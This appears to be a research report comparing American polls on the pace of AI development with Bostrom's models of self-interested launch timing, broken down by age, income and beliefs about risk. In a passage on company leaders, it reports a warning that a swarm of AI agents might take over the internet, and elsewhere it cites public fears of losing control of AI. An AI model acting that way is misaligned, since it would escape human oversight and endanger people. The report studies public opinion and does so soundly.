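Likely voters in the institute's poll also chose between a government that helps American companies "develop AI quickly" and one that reviews advanced models for safety before release. Support for quick development was 28% among those aged 18 to 34 and 9% among those aged 65 and over. The oldest group was the least likely to choose speed, even though the question gave any older people who privately wanted faster AI a respectable way to say so.

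None of these polls found a majority of older people in favour of speed. Together they suggest that older people are somewhere between about as likely as younger people to favour it and moderately less likely, contrary to the prediction. Two results do support the prediction, from Fox in December and AP-NORC in September, but the news reports don't give their sizes.

### Why the polls disagree

Some of the disagreement is probably due to chance. A poll of 1,000 people may include about 200 young adults and somewhat more people over 65. Sampling error can easily produce a gap of up to ten points between two groups of 200, and weighting adds to the uncertainty. The ten-point gap in the AI Policy Institute's question about a ban or no regulation could therefore be due to chance. The gaps of 15 points on AI smarter than humans and 19 points on speed are too big to be explained by sampling error.

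Wording matters too. Fox polled similar samples of voters in December and January, six weeks apart, and found opposite age patterns. The December question mentioned China and the January one did not. Older voters care more about foreign rivals: in the AI Policy Institute's poll, 87% of those over 65 and 54% of those under 35 ranked keeping AI from America's enemies above letting developers innovate. So the December result may reflect views on China more than views on AI. But the institute's question about speed also mentioned staying ahead of foreign competitors, and the oldest voters were the least attracted to speed. That question cited cyberattacks and bioweapons as reasons for review, so voters worried about national security had a reason to choose either side.

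The option to answer "not sure" could also hide a difference between age groups. When Pew Research Center asked about AI's effect on society, 21% of people over 65 and 8% of people under 30 were unsure. If the same shares were unsure about the pace of AI, and 63% of each group said "too quickly", the figure among people with an opinion would be 80% for the older group and 68% for the younger one. That is close to what YouGov found in a poll where everyone in the published results gave an opinion. This is a conjecture, because the rates of uncertainty come from a different question. It also cannot explain AP-NORC's result, since almost nobody in that poll withheld an opinion.

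The way pollsters recruit young people may also explain why their results differ. YouGov and the AI Policy Institute use voluntary panels, while Pew, AP-NORC and the Annenberg Public Policy Center recruit at random. In late May, YouGov found that 32% of people under 30 would support a data centre in their community, compared with 22% of older people. In June and July, Annenberg found support of 8% among people under 30 and 17% among people over 65. Annenberg offered a neutral option, which would lower support in every group but would not obviously make young people less supportive than older people.

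Predictions about jobs show the same pattern. CBS News (2026), using a YouGov sample in May, found young people somewhat less likely than older people to expect AI to reduce jobs. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll, which dials telephone numbers at random, found that 81% of Generation Z expected fewer jobs, against 66% of boomers. If voluntary panels attract young people who like technology or who answer carelessly, their results will make the young look less cautious than they are. This is a reason to trust Pew's survey, which found little difference by age, more than the surveys that found large differences.

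Age groups also differ in their demographic make-up. Fox found that women, white voters and Democrats were more likely to say AI was moving too fast. In the AI Policy Institute's sample, 90% of voters over 65 were white, compared with 49% of those under 35. But race explains little of the age gap. If voters of each race had answered the question about AI smarter than humans at their own group's average rate, regardless of age, the gap would have been under three points instead of 15. Party explains even less in that sample, because Democrats made up 39% of the youngest group and 38% of the oldest.

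Party could matter more in the AP-NORC poll, where Democrats and Republicans differ by 22 points. Young Americans lean Democratic, so some of their extra worry may be partisan. But if the young group had ten points more Democrats and ten points fewer Republicans than the old group, party would explain only about two points of the difference between them.

### Familiarity and jobs

People who use AI heavily are more optimistic about it than people who don't use it. In the summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 29% of heavy users thought AI would be good for the country over the next ten years, compared with 9% of non-users. But the age group that uses chatbots most is also the most pessimistic. Pew Research Center found that 66% of people under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of people over 65, but 48% of the younger group expected AI to harm society, compared with 35% of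 the older group. Other influences on young people's views outweigh the effect of familiarity.

Older people have less time to wait for medical advances, and retirement gives them a second selfish reason to want faster AI, because they have less to lose from automation. In Annenberg's spring survey, 44% of people aged 30 to 49 and 29% of people under 30 worried about losing work or hours to AI. Only 8% of people over 65 did, mainly because 73% of that age group were not working.

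However, groups that worry more about jobs are not always more likely to think AI is moving too fast. In YouGov's early May poll, 60% of adults under 30 were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families depended on. They were more worried about this than older people, but less likely to say that AI was moving too fast.

### Age or generation

A gap between old and young people in a single poll can have two causes. Being 75 may change what people want, for instance because they have little time left. Or people born around 1950 may share attitudes that don't change as they age, perhaps from growing up without computers. Only the first cause bears on the models, which are about remaining years. Polling the same age groups repeatedly can begin to separate the two, because a generation carries its attitudes into older age groups, while the effects of being a certain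 age stay in the same age group.

Pew Research Center has asked the same question since 2021 about how people feel about AI in daily life, though the question doesn't cover the pace of AI. Pew's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) gives the share of each age group that is more concerned than excited.

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
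| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

In 2024 the share of people more concerned than excited about AI was 20 points higher in the oldest group than in the youngest. Two years later the gap was four points, and people in their fifties and early sixties were less concerned than people in their twenties. Aging and generational replacement are too slow to explain this change. Most of the birth years in the youngest group in 2021 were still in it in 2026. If those people had stayed at the group's 2021 average of 31%, almost 90% of the newcomers, aged 18 to 22, would have had to be more concerned than excited to bring the group to 55%.

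So young people changed their minds, and something during these years affected them more than it affected older people. The job market may be part of the reason. The share of people under 30 who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults are now just as likely as those 30 to 64* (2026).

Because of these shifts, the age gap in any single year is a poor guide to how having little time left affects opinion. A 70-year-old in 2021 had roughly as many years ahead as a 70-year-old in 2026, so any effect of remaining life expectancy should be present in every row of the table. If there is such an effect, other influences have outweighed it every time, because the oldest group was more concerned than the youngest in all six years.

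### The very old, the sick and the poor

Most pollsters put everyone over 65 in one group, although a healthy 66-year-old may have two decades left and a 90-year-old only a few years. The Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026 reports separately on people born between 1928 and 1945, who are about 80 or older. In models of the self-interested case for speed, they have the most to gain from faster AI. Half of them were not excited about AI at all, compared with 26% of Generation Z. But they were also the least likely of any generation to be very concerned, at 31%.

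Many of them had no view. Half said they knew hardly anything about AI, and when Quinnipiac asked whether it would do more good or more harm in health care, 33% said good, 35% said harm and 31% gave no opinion. The group surveyed was probably small, and it is hard to infer a considered preference about the speed of medical progress from these answers.

None of the polls described here breaks down its results by disability, chronic disease or terminal illness, so they don't test the prediction that sick people want faster AI. An ordinary poll could hardly test it. About 1% of American adults die each year, so a sample of 1,000 would include around ten people in their last year of life, and fewer in practice because very ill people seldom answer pollsters. Age is a poor substitute for data on illness, since many people over 65 are well and some people are dying at 35. Researchers would have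 to recruit seriously ill people through hospitals or patients' organisations.

Income breakdowns exist for some questions about AI, but not for how fast people want it to develop. The closest is for a Quinnipiac University Poll question about whether AI was developing faster than people had expected. Answers hardly varied by income, with 48% of people in households earning under $50,000 and 49% in those earning over $200,000 saying it was.

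Expectations of benefit differ far more, and poorer people expect less. In the same poll, 26% of the lowest income group and 52% of the highest thought AI would do more good than harm in their daily lives. The figures for health care were 34% and 66%. Poorer Americans also worry more about work. YouGov found that 56% of people with family incomes under $50,000 feared for jobs they relied on, compared with 47% of people with higher incomes.

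Poorer voters were less pessimistic about inequality, however. Balara reports that 37% of voters earning under $50,000 expected AI to increase income inequality, compared with 49% of those earning more. Results by education, a rough proxy for income, are also mixed. According to the AI Policy Institute, 25% of voters without a college degree chose a ban on more powerful AI over safety standards, compared with 13% of graduates. But voters without a degree were also slightly more likely to choose helping companies develop AI quickly (21% to 17%).

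The poor people in Bostrom's argument live mostly outside the United States, in countries where life expectancy is much lower. Ipsos found high enthusiasm in Indonesia and Thailand, but this fits the prediction only loosely because its samples there were richer than the general population.

### Comparing people who believe the same things

None of these comparisons controls for people's beliefs about the risk and the benefits. The models predict only that an old person should want an earlier launch than a young person with the same beliefs, and differences in belief can easily reverse the order. In the earlier example of three ages, with flat death rates and 10% yearly safety progress, an 80-year-old who thinks a launch today would be 80% likely to kill everyone should want to wait about four years. A 20-year-old who puts the risk at 10% should want to launch at once. A poll would record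 the 80-year-old as more cautious, even though both preferences follow from the model.

Beliefs about AI differ by age, but not always in ways that favor speed. In the spring survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 63% of people over 65 and 43% of people under 30 expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research. This difference should make older people keener on speed, and it shows that they have not overlooked the medical case for it. But 89% of voters over 65 and 77% of those under 35 agreed with the AI Policy Institute that there was a serious risk of losing control of powerful AI, which should make older people more cautious. Pew Research Center found that 17% of people over 65 thought AI would be good for them personally over the next 20 years, a slightly lower share than in any other age group, and 29% were not sure.

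People also disagree about what AI can do. In a YouGov poll, 21% of adults under 45 said AI already thinks and reasons better than humans, compared with 14% of those 45 and over. Someone who believes AI imitates human thought poorly has little reason to expect it to cure ageing soon.

In a fair test, researchers would ask each respondent to estimate the probability of catastrophe, how fast safety work is reducing it, and their own chance of living longer if a launch succeeded. They would then ask when each respondent wanted the launch, and compare old and young people whose estimates matched. The question about living longer needs careful wording. An old person may expect nothing from AI only because she assumes it will arrive after her death, but in the models that risk is the reason for her to want an earlier launch. Researchers should therefore ask what she would expect from a successful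 launch tomorrow.

The published tables don't allow this comparison because they sort answers by age or by belief, never both. YouGov's late May poll comes closest. The same respondents answered questions about the pace of AI, its likely effect on their own lives, and whether everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds artificial superintelligence (22% agreed and 50% disagreed). With the individual answers, a researcher could compare older and younger people who gave the same answer about superintelligence and expected similar effects on themselves. The comparison would still be rough, since "positive impact" might mean a cure for cancer or help with email, and agreeing with a statement doesn't show how probable someone thinks it is.

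## The view that wanting slower AI is consistent with the models

A purely self-interested person can accept Bostrom's timing models and still want AI to slow down. In those models, delay is better whenever a launch today would be dangerous enough and safety work is useful enough. If most people believe both conditions hold, the polls are consistent with the models.

### How much risk justifies waiting

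The timing rule gives a launch date for a given level of risk. It also gives the level of risk at which a person should want to wait. For someone with 40 years left to live, that level is about 19% if safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and about 54% if it removes only 2%.

The threshold moves with the rate of safety progress. Suppose a person puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% and, as in the model, has a 2.5% chance of dying in the next year. A launch today has an even chance of success, so waiting a year lowers the person's chance of reaching the long life that follows a good launch by about 1.25 percentage points. If a year of safety work cuts the risk by 10%, it adds 5 points to that chance, and waiting is much better than launching now. If it cuts the risk by only 2%, it adds one point, and waiting is slightly worse.

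If safety work achieves nothing, a delay uses up part of a person's life without making the launch safer. The threshold is then 97%, the same as in the choice between launching now and never launching. Someone who puts the risk above that should want no launch at all. So in this model, a person who thinks superintelligence is very dangerous and safety research is useless has no self-interested reason to ask for a delay of a few years.

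| Share of remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Threshold with 60 years left | With 40 years left | With 9 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 97% | 99% |
| 2% | 43% | 54% | 84% |
| 5% | 23% | 32% | 68% |
| 10% | 13% | 19% | 51% |
| 20% | 7% | 10% | 33% |

These thresholds follow from Bostrom's formula with flat death rates, which overstate how many people would die during a delay. A death rate of 2.5% a year among eight billion people would mean almost 550,000 deaths a day, more than three times the 170,000 that Bostrom cites. At 170,000 deaths a day, the yearly rate is just under 0.8%, and the threshold for the world's population falls from 19% to about 6% at 10% progress, and from 54% to about 25% at 2% progress. An American aged 40 has roughly a 0.2% chance of dying within a year and, at 10% progress, should want at least a short delay if the risk is above 2%.

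This greatly strengthens the case that the polls and the models are compatible, because with realistic death rates, a middle-aged person can have a selfish reason to want delay without being pessimistic about AI.

### What the public believes about extinction

Pollsters seldom ask the public for a numerical probability, but the research group Rethink Priorities has asked Americans how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was around 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%.

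An estimate of 15% is just below the 19% threshold for a person with 40 years left, but far above the threshold with realistic death rates. Under those rates, a 40-year-old who believed the 15% estimate should want to wait about 12 years at 10% progress, while one who answered 1% should want little or no delay. The survey therefore suggests that roughly half the public, perhaps more, had a self-interested reason to want AI slowed, while a sizeable minority did not.

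However, the survey question doesn't quite match the model, which uses the chance of catastrophe if superintelligence were launched today. Most people would presumably put that chance higher than their estimate for 2100, which allows for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence this century, and for decades of safety work if somebody does. The survey also came before the public alarm of 2026.

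Polls from 2026 offered answers in words instead of numbers. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In total, 73% were concerned (38% very and 35% somewhat), while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

The 73% cannot be used as a probability. Concern reflects how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is, so a parent may be very concerned about a one-in-a-thousand danger to a child. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain and unavoidable may have stopped worrying about it. People can also agree that something "could potentially" happen even if they think the chance is very small. Two respondents who both say they are "very concerned" might put the risk at 0.5% and 90%, and the timing rule would usually imply opposite choices for them.

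A poll for *Politico* in the same month came closer to asking about likelihood. It found that 63% of Americans saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026). *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that 17% were "almost certain" it could and that 22% saw a very small risk or none. That 17% is above nearly every threshold in the table. "Moderate" is harder to place. If it means 20% or more, almost two-thirds of Americans should want to wait at 10% progress, even with the flat death rate. If it means 5%, the case for waiting depends on using realistic death rates.

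The share was much lower when people were asked whether extinction was likely. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters for *The Argument*, an American magazine, 27% said it was, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). The poll ended on 3 June, before the September alarm, which may explain part of the difference. Only 6% of those voters named AI as one of their two most important issues.

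That mismatch raises doubts about how seriously people mean their answers. A voter who expected AI to kill everyone would presumably rank it above petrol prices. But people can leave a danger off their list because they feel helpless. Fortune reports that the Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press brought up the film *Terminator* and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

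Groups that see more danger tend to want more caution. Landymore reports that 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw a moderate or higher risk, and 58% said AI was now advanced enough that development should pause. Among Trump voters the figures were 60% and 44%. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about that outcome, compared with 42% and 45% in 2023. This pattern is consistent with beliefs about risk driving views on pace, but party loyalty could also be driving both, since President Trump has argued against a slowdown.

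Wanting slower AI is consistent with the models only if people also think that delay would make AI safer. Polls offer some indirect evidence that they do. Quinnipiac found that 91% thought it important for the United States to set up guardrails for AI. In the Future of Life Institute survey, half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would seriously harm humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Someone who thought safeguards were useless would have little reason to want them. But no poll has asked how much risk a year of safety work removes, and the table shows that this matters as much as the level of risk.

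### Company leaders call for a slowdown

In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies made a similar argument in public. A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused it of gambling with people's lives. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities, "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed the same day.

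*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and committed Anthropic to this at once. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes a more ambitious proposal, an international "speed limit" on AI systems that can build improved versions of themselves. Amodei thought this would be among the hardest measures to agree on.

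The essay's argument has the same structure as the timing rule: the danger is high and safety work reduces it, so more time is worth having. Amodei also believes that AI could bring great benefits, so his position shows that a person can expect those benefits and still want AI to arrive later.

Some people doubted the companies' motives. Berkowitz quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who said the plan would concentrate power in Anthropic. In the *Politico* poll, 26% thought AI leaders' warnings about extinction were a marketing stunt, and Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in those leaders. But the leaders cannot have created the majority for slower AI, because 63% of Americans had already told Pew in February, seven months before the essay, that AI was moving too fast.

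The polls suggest that many people had reasons other than fear of extinction for wanting AI to slow down. If September's warnings made people more afraid, and fear drives their views on pace, the share saying "too fast" should have risen, but AP-NORC's figure at the end of the month was almost the same as Pew's earlier one. This is only a hint, because no poll repeated the same extinction question before and after the warnings.

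### Fast to the capability, then a pause

Bostrom's more detailed models also support a delay, but at a particular point in development. In his multiphase model, the first phase lasts until developers have a system they could deploy as superintelligence. In the second, they deliberately pause before deploying it widely.

Bostrom expects safety work to be most productive at the start of the pause. Before then, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once the more capable system exists, they can examine it, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He assumes safety progress will be very rapid for some weeks or months, fast for about a year after that, close to its pre-pause pace for several more years, and then very slow. In most of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

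An example with invented rates shows why the pause is short. Suppose the risk is 50% when the system is ready, and safety work removes 70% of it in the first year but only 5% a year after that. During the first year, the threshold for a person with 40 years left to live is about 2%, so waiting is better for them. By the end of that year the risk has fallen to 15%. Slower progress then raises the threshold to 32%, which is above the remaining risk, so launching is better for them. A 15% chance of killing everyone is still very high, but in the model another year of slow work would not reduce it enough to justify the delay.

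The same example shows why Bostrom would hurry through the first phase. Suppose safety work before the system exists also removes 5% of the risk a year. One more year of it would lower the final risk from 15% to 14.25%, a gain of 0.75 percentage points. But waiting also carries a 2.5% chance of dying during the year, which, multiplied by an 85% chance of a successful launch, is a loss of about 2.1 points. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he lets the decision-maker choose the length of both phases, the best launch date is often earlier than it would have been by default.

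This advice to hurry depends on the death rate. At the world's present rate of just under 0.8% a year, waiting the extra year in the example loses about 0.7 points, roughly as much as it gains. For a 40-year-old American, it loses less than 0.2 points, so the slower approach is clearly better. If early safety work were more productive, the case for slowing down would be even stronger.

"Slow down, don't stop" matches the second half of Bostrom's advice, since most respondents want care and few want AI given up for good. Even Quinnipiac's strictest option, to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, resembles a version of the model in which the launch depends on test results. In that version, the decision-maker starts with seven equally likely levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. The chance that a system fails a test equals its risk. Ignoring any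 safety work done in the meantime, one pass lowers the average estimate to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%. The best policy is to launch fairly soon if the tests go well and keep working if they don't.

But respondents who say that AI is developing too fast are talking about the present, which Bostrom places in the first phase. Taken literally, their answer contradicts the advice to move quickly towards the capability. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom gave a further reason to delay any pause for as long as possible: AI that falls short of superintelligence might speed up research on ageing, and longer lives would make waiting less harmful. He also worries that a pause that comes too early would seem pointless and make people less willing to pause when it mattered.

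People who want a slowdown now could answer that the important phase has already begun. In the *Politico* poll, 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify a pause, which is a judgement about timing as well as danger. Bostrom accepts that AI may spread through the economy in small steps rather than in a single launch. If so, researchers are already studying systems that matter, and slowing down today may bring some of the gains that he reserves for the pause. Few respondents probably reason this way, though. The pace questions don't distinguish between building a system and deploying it, so a person who wanted fast research and slow deployment would have no good way to say so.

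### Old people, misuse and jobs

Wanting slower AI is easiest to reconcile with the models for young and middle-aged people. For someone with nine years left to live, the threshold in the table is 51% at 10% progress and 84% at 2% progress. Realistic death rates lower the 51% threshold to about a third for an 80-year-old and to about 15% for a 70-year-old, whose chance of dying within a year is around 2%. Many people over 65 may well put the risk above 15%, so a good deal of caution in that age group can be consistent with the models.

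The models fit the pattern across ages less well. If everyone put the risk at 10%, a 40-year-old should want to wait and a 70-year-old should want to launch at once. Most of the polls show older people about as cautious as younger ones, or more so, though AP-NORC and one Fox News poll found the reverse. Different beliefs about the risk could offset the difference in remaining years, but older people would have to think the risk was several times as high, and no poll has measured whether they do. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, a larger share of the oldest voters than of the youngest saw a serious risk of losing control of AI. That fits this explanation, but the poll didn't measure how large they thought the risk was.

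When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. In the model, misuse of a superintelligence can be a reason to wait, because someone might use it to kill everyone and safety work might prevent that. But misuse of weaker AI raises the death rate before launch, so a person who fears it has a selfish reason to want a successful superintelligence sooner. Bostrom mentions new bioweapons and swarms of autonomous drones as possible dangers from weaker AI. If they doubled the death rate of a person with 40 years left, the threshold at 10% progress would rise from 19% to about 32%.

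Fear for jobs fits the models even less well. In the AP-NORC poll, people were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. A worker may reasonably want AI to slow down to keep a good job for another ten years, but that benefit is tiny compared with the 1,400 years to be gained in the model. Even if keeping the job made a year of waiting twice as valuable, the extra value would equal a rise of only 0.07 percentage points in the chance of a successful launch. Workers who put their jobs first give them far more weight than they would have in the model, perhaps because they don't expect to receive those 1,400 years.

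## The view that people do not expect the benefits to reach them

Bostrom's models assume that a successful launch would give about 1,400 years of life to everyone then alive. Many people may not expect to get those years. Some doubt that AI will transform medicine, and others think it will but expect companies to sell the results to the rich. Some people would also turn down a very long life. Each of these attitudes gives a self-interested person less reason to accept danger for the sake of speed.

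### What a small chance of a long life is worth

The launch-or-never test, which compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, can include such doubts. Let s be the benefit probability, a person's own estimate of the chance that, if the launch succeeds, they will receive greatly extended life. A person with 40 years left gets 1,400 years if the treatments reach them, and the same 40 years as before if they don't. With x as the catastrophe probability, a launch raises life expectancy if

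(1 − x)(1,400s + 40(1 − s)) > 40.

If s is 1%, a successful launch is worth 14 + 39.6 = 53.6 expected years. The person should then accept a launch only if its chance of success is above 40/53.6, so the probability of catastrophe must be below about 25%, compared with 97% for someone certain of the benefits. The formula with s and the results derived from it here are this report's calculations, not Bostrom's.

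| Benefit probability | Highest acceptable risk with 60 years left | With 40 years left | With 9 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96% | 97% | 99% |
| 10% | 69% | 77% | 94% |
| 1% | 18% | 25% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 3% | 13% |

The limit on acceptable risk falls slowly at first as people grow more doubtful that they will benefit, because the potential benefit is so large. Someone who says "I'll probably never see any of that" may still put the chance at 10%, and by this test a person with 40 years left should then accept a risk of death of up to 77%. The test favours caution only when people are almost certain they won't benefit. But a person can be that doubtful without being unusually cynical, because superintelligence must find a way to stop ageing and the treatment must also reach them. Someone who gives each of these a one-in-ten chance puts their chance of benefiting at 1%.

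Doubt also lengthens the best wait in the timing model, because a person who doubts the benefits expects to lose less by dying before the launch. A successful launch is worth W = 1,400s + 40(1 − s) years on average, and the best time to launch is when the risk falls to (m₀ − 1/W)/(m₀ + k). In the earlier case of a 50% starting risk and 10% yearly safety progress, a person with 40 years left who is sure of the benefits should wait about 9 years. The wait rises to between 11 and 12 years if the benefit probability is 10%, and to 22 years if it is 1%. These figures assume flat death rates, and realistic rates would make the waits longer. A person with strong doubts should therefore want AI to arrive much later without wanting it stopped for good, which is roughly what most respondents tell pollsters.

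Doubt about receiving the benefits does less to explain older people's views. If everyone has the same chance of benefiting, a person with 9 years left always accepts more risk than people with longer left. Even with a 1% chance of benefiting, that person would accept a risk of up to 61%. To be as cautious as someone with 40 years left, they would need a chance of benefiting about four and a half times lower than that person's. To be as cautious as someone with 60 years left, they would need one about seven times lower.

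An old person has reason to give a lower estimate, because treatments take time to arrive. Bostrom, writing about AI that falls short of superintelligence, points out that new medicines must pass long clinical trials and then take more years to reach large numbers of people. If effective treatments came ten years after a successful launch, 56% of today's 80-year-olds and under 1% of 20-year-olds would have died before they arrived, according to American life tables. That would cut the 80-year-old's probability of benefiting by slightly more than half. Only a delay closer to twenty years, which few 80-year-olds would survive, would cancel the whole effect of age.

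Slightly more doubt about receiving the benefits would cancel the extra impatience that Bostrom infers poor people should have, other things equal. Suppose a poor person has 30 years left to live and a richer person has 40. The two would accept the same risk if the richer person saw a 10% chance of benefiting and the poorer person about 7.4%. Poor people probably do have more doubt, and anyone who expects money to decide who gets the treatments would predict a much wider gap than this.

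The test above assumes that people who miss out on the benefits carry on as before, but they might lose their work or their influence over those who govern them. Suppose a person who misses out has the same 40 years but finds them 20% worse, so that they count as 32. At a benefit probability of 10%, the limit falls only from 77% to 76%. At 1%, it halves from 25% to 12%. At 0.1%, a successful launch is worth only about 33 of today's years, fewer than the 40 the person already has. This person should refuse even a launch that is certain to be safe, so no amount of safety research will change the decision. The same is true at any benefit probability below about 0.6%.

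### Cures for cancer, but not for ageing

No pollster has asked people how likely they think they are to benefit from AI. But several have asked what AI will do for medicine, and most Americans expect it to help. In two surveys in 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's likely impact in 13 areas over the next ten years. Medical research was the only area where more people expected a positive impact than a negative one, by 57% to 16%. For personal privacy, 6% expected a positive impact and 69% a negative one.

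Annenberg asked its question on medicine at the same time as Pew's February survey, in which 63% said that AI was moving too fast. If both samples represent the country, at least a fifth of Americans held both opinions, since Annenberg's 57% and Pew's 63% add up to 120%. The overlap is probably larger.

Other surveys find similar confidence in AI's scientific promise. In September the CBS News poll found Americans optimistic about scientific advances from AI. In the spring YouGov found that 65% agreed with a remark by Google's chief executive, presented without his name, that AI will open up ways of doing things that nobody can imagine today. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 66% thought AI in science would let humanity push beyond its current limits and 70% expected unintended harmful outcomes, so at least a third of respondents must have expected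 both. Disbelief in the technology therefore cannot be the main reason people want it slower.

A person can believe in medical research without expecting better care. In an April 2025 Quinnipiac University Poll, 59% of respondents thought AI would do more good than harm in "medical advances", and 24% expected more harm. When the question was about "health care" instead, in March 2026, 43% expected more good and 45% more harm. Views of AI became more negative over that year, but the share expecting it to do more good in daily life fell by only four points, from 38% to 34%. Much of the 16-point difference in the medical questions is therefore probably due to wording, since "medical advances" suggests research and "health care" suggests waiting for treatment and paying for it.

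The 2025 poll also asked whether people would be comfortable with AI screening health insurance claims, and 71% said no. Quinnipiac's 2026 poll asked people to imagine an AI tool proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, only 3% would rely on the tool alone, and 81% wanted a human involved as well.

People also seem more ready to expect cures for diseases than much longer lives. The best evidence is old. In 2013 Pew Research Center asked Americans about "radical life extension", treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. *Living to 120 and Beyond* reports that 69% expected a cure for most cancers by 2050, but only 25% thought the average American would definitely or probably live to 120 by then. Twice as many, 50%, expected cloning to bring back an extinct animal. Most respondents had no particular reason to think of AI,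 and over half had never heard of radical life extension.

If people today still make this distinction, their optimism about medical research justifies accepting much less risk than Bostrom's models do. Suppose someone is sure that AI will cure several major diseases and so add five years to their life, but sees no chance that it will end ageing. With 40 years left, the highest acceptable risk in the launch-or-never test is 1 − 40/45, or 11%. With 9 years left, it is 36%. A person could sincerely tell Annenberg that AI will have a "very positive" impact on medicine, as 28% did, and still have good selfish reasons to refuse a gamble with a 20% risk.

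People who expect AI to do more good are less likely to want more regulation. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) groups respondents by the effect they expect AI to have on the country. Among those who expect a very negative effect, 83% say the government has done too little to regulate AI, compared with 43% of those who expect a very positive effect. The 40-point gap suggests that expected benefits matter a great deal, although pessimists may want rules because they foresee harm, not because they expect no benefit. Many optimists also want more regulation, though the figure for them is imprecise because the group has only about 90 people.

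Doubt that AI will help medicine is an especially weak explanation among older people. They were more likely than the young to expect AI to help medical research, and in Quinnipiac's 2026 poll 48% of baby boomers thought AI would do more good than harm in health care, compared with 44% of Generation Z. Older people are less hopeful about AI's effect on their own lives. YouGov found that 45% of adults under 45 expected AI to have a positive impact on them personally and 32% a negative one, compared with 31% and 38% of those aged 45 and over. A 70-year-old may well believe that AI will produce remarkable medicines but that only other people will benefit from them. However, the question about personal impact covers everything from chatbots to scams, so it is at best a rough measure of that belief.

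### Who would share in the gains

Distrust of AI companies would explain why people believe in the discoveries but doubt that they will benefit from them. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 71% of respondents thought AI companies and developers were trying to make scientific and medical advances, 78% thought they were trying to replace human workers, and 78% thought they were trying to give themselves more power. At least 49% must therefore have thought the companies wanted both the advances and more power for themselves.

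In a Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026, only 5% of Americans said that the people or organisations leading the development of AI represented their interests, 47% said they did not, and 46% did not know enough to say. A year earlier the figures were 5%, 37% and 54%, so many of the undecided seem to have since decided that the leaders do not represent them. In September, Quinnipiac found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all.

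Adults trust businesses in general only slightly more. Semafor reports that 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly, according to a 2026 survey by Bentley University and Gallup. Attitudes had been improving for two years before the survey, and Gallup (2026) notes that young adults have since become especially sceptical.

People who distrust AI companies may also doubt that the government would make the companies share the benefits, because trust in the government is low too. University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* reports that 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly. Even so, people seem to want regulators to be in charge. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide how advanced AI develops, international scientific organisations,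 national regulators and independent scientific organisations all came ahead of the companies.

Distrust of this kind can lower people's estimate of their own chance of benefiting, but it doesn't have to. Someone may think a drug company's executives are greedy and still expect to buy its drugs, because greedy executives want customers. The belief that only a few people would get the treatments is more relevant. In a 2013 Pew survey, 79% of Americans said that everyone who wanted life-extending treatments should be able to get them, but 66% expected that only the wealthy would.

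Even someone with that belief could expect a fairly high chance of benefiting, if the treatments become cheaper. If the price took twenty years to come down, a 40-year-old would probably still be alive, but an 80-year-old almost certainly would not. High initial prices would therefore mainly exclude the old and the poor, who, in Bostrom's argument, should be most eager for an early launch. His argument depends on the treatments becoming cheap quickly as well as being effective. In its favour, superintelligence might make drugs and care very cheap to produce, and a government that pays for old people's medical care would save money if they stopped getting ill. But someone who expects one company to own the superintelligence has little reason to count on low prices.

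Income affects what people expect from AI much more than whether they trust its leaders. In Quinnipiac's survey, 45% of people in the poorest households, with incomes under $50,000, said that the leaders of AI did not represent their interests, compared with 48% in the richest, with incomes over $200,000. Yet the richest were almost twice as likely to expect AI to do more good than harm in health care. Rich people can apparently expect good treatment without feeling represented, perhaps because they are used to paying for it. This gap in expectations supports the idea that poorer Americans expect others to get the benefits, and it is stronger evidence than the general distrust of AI companies, which rich and poor share.

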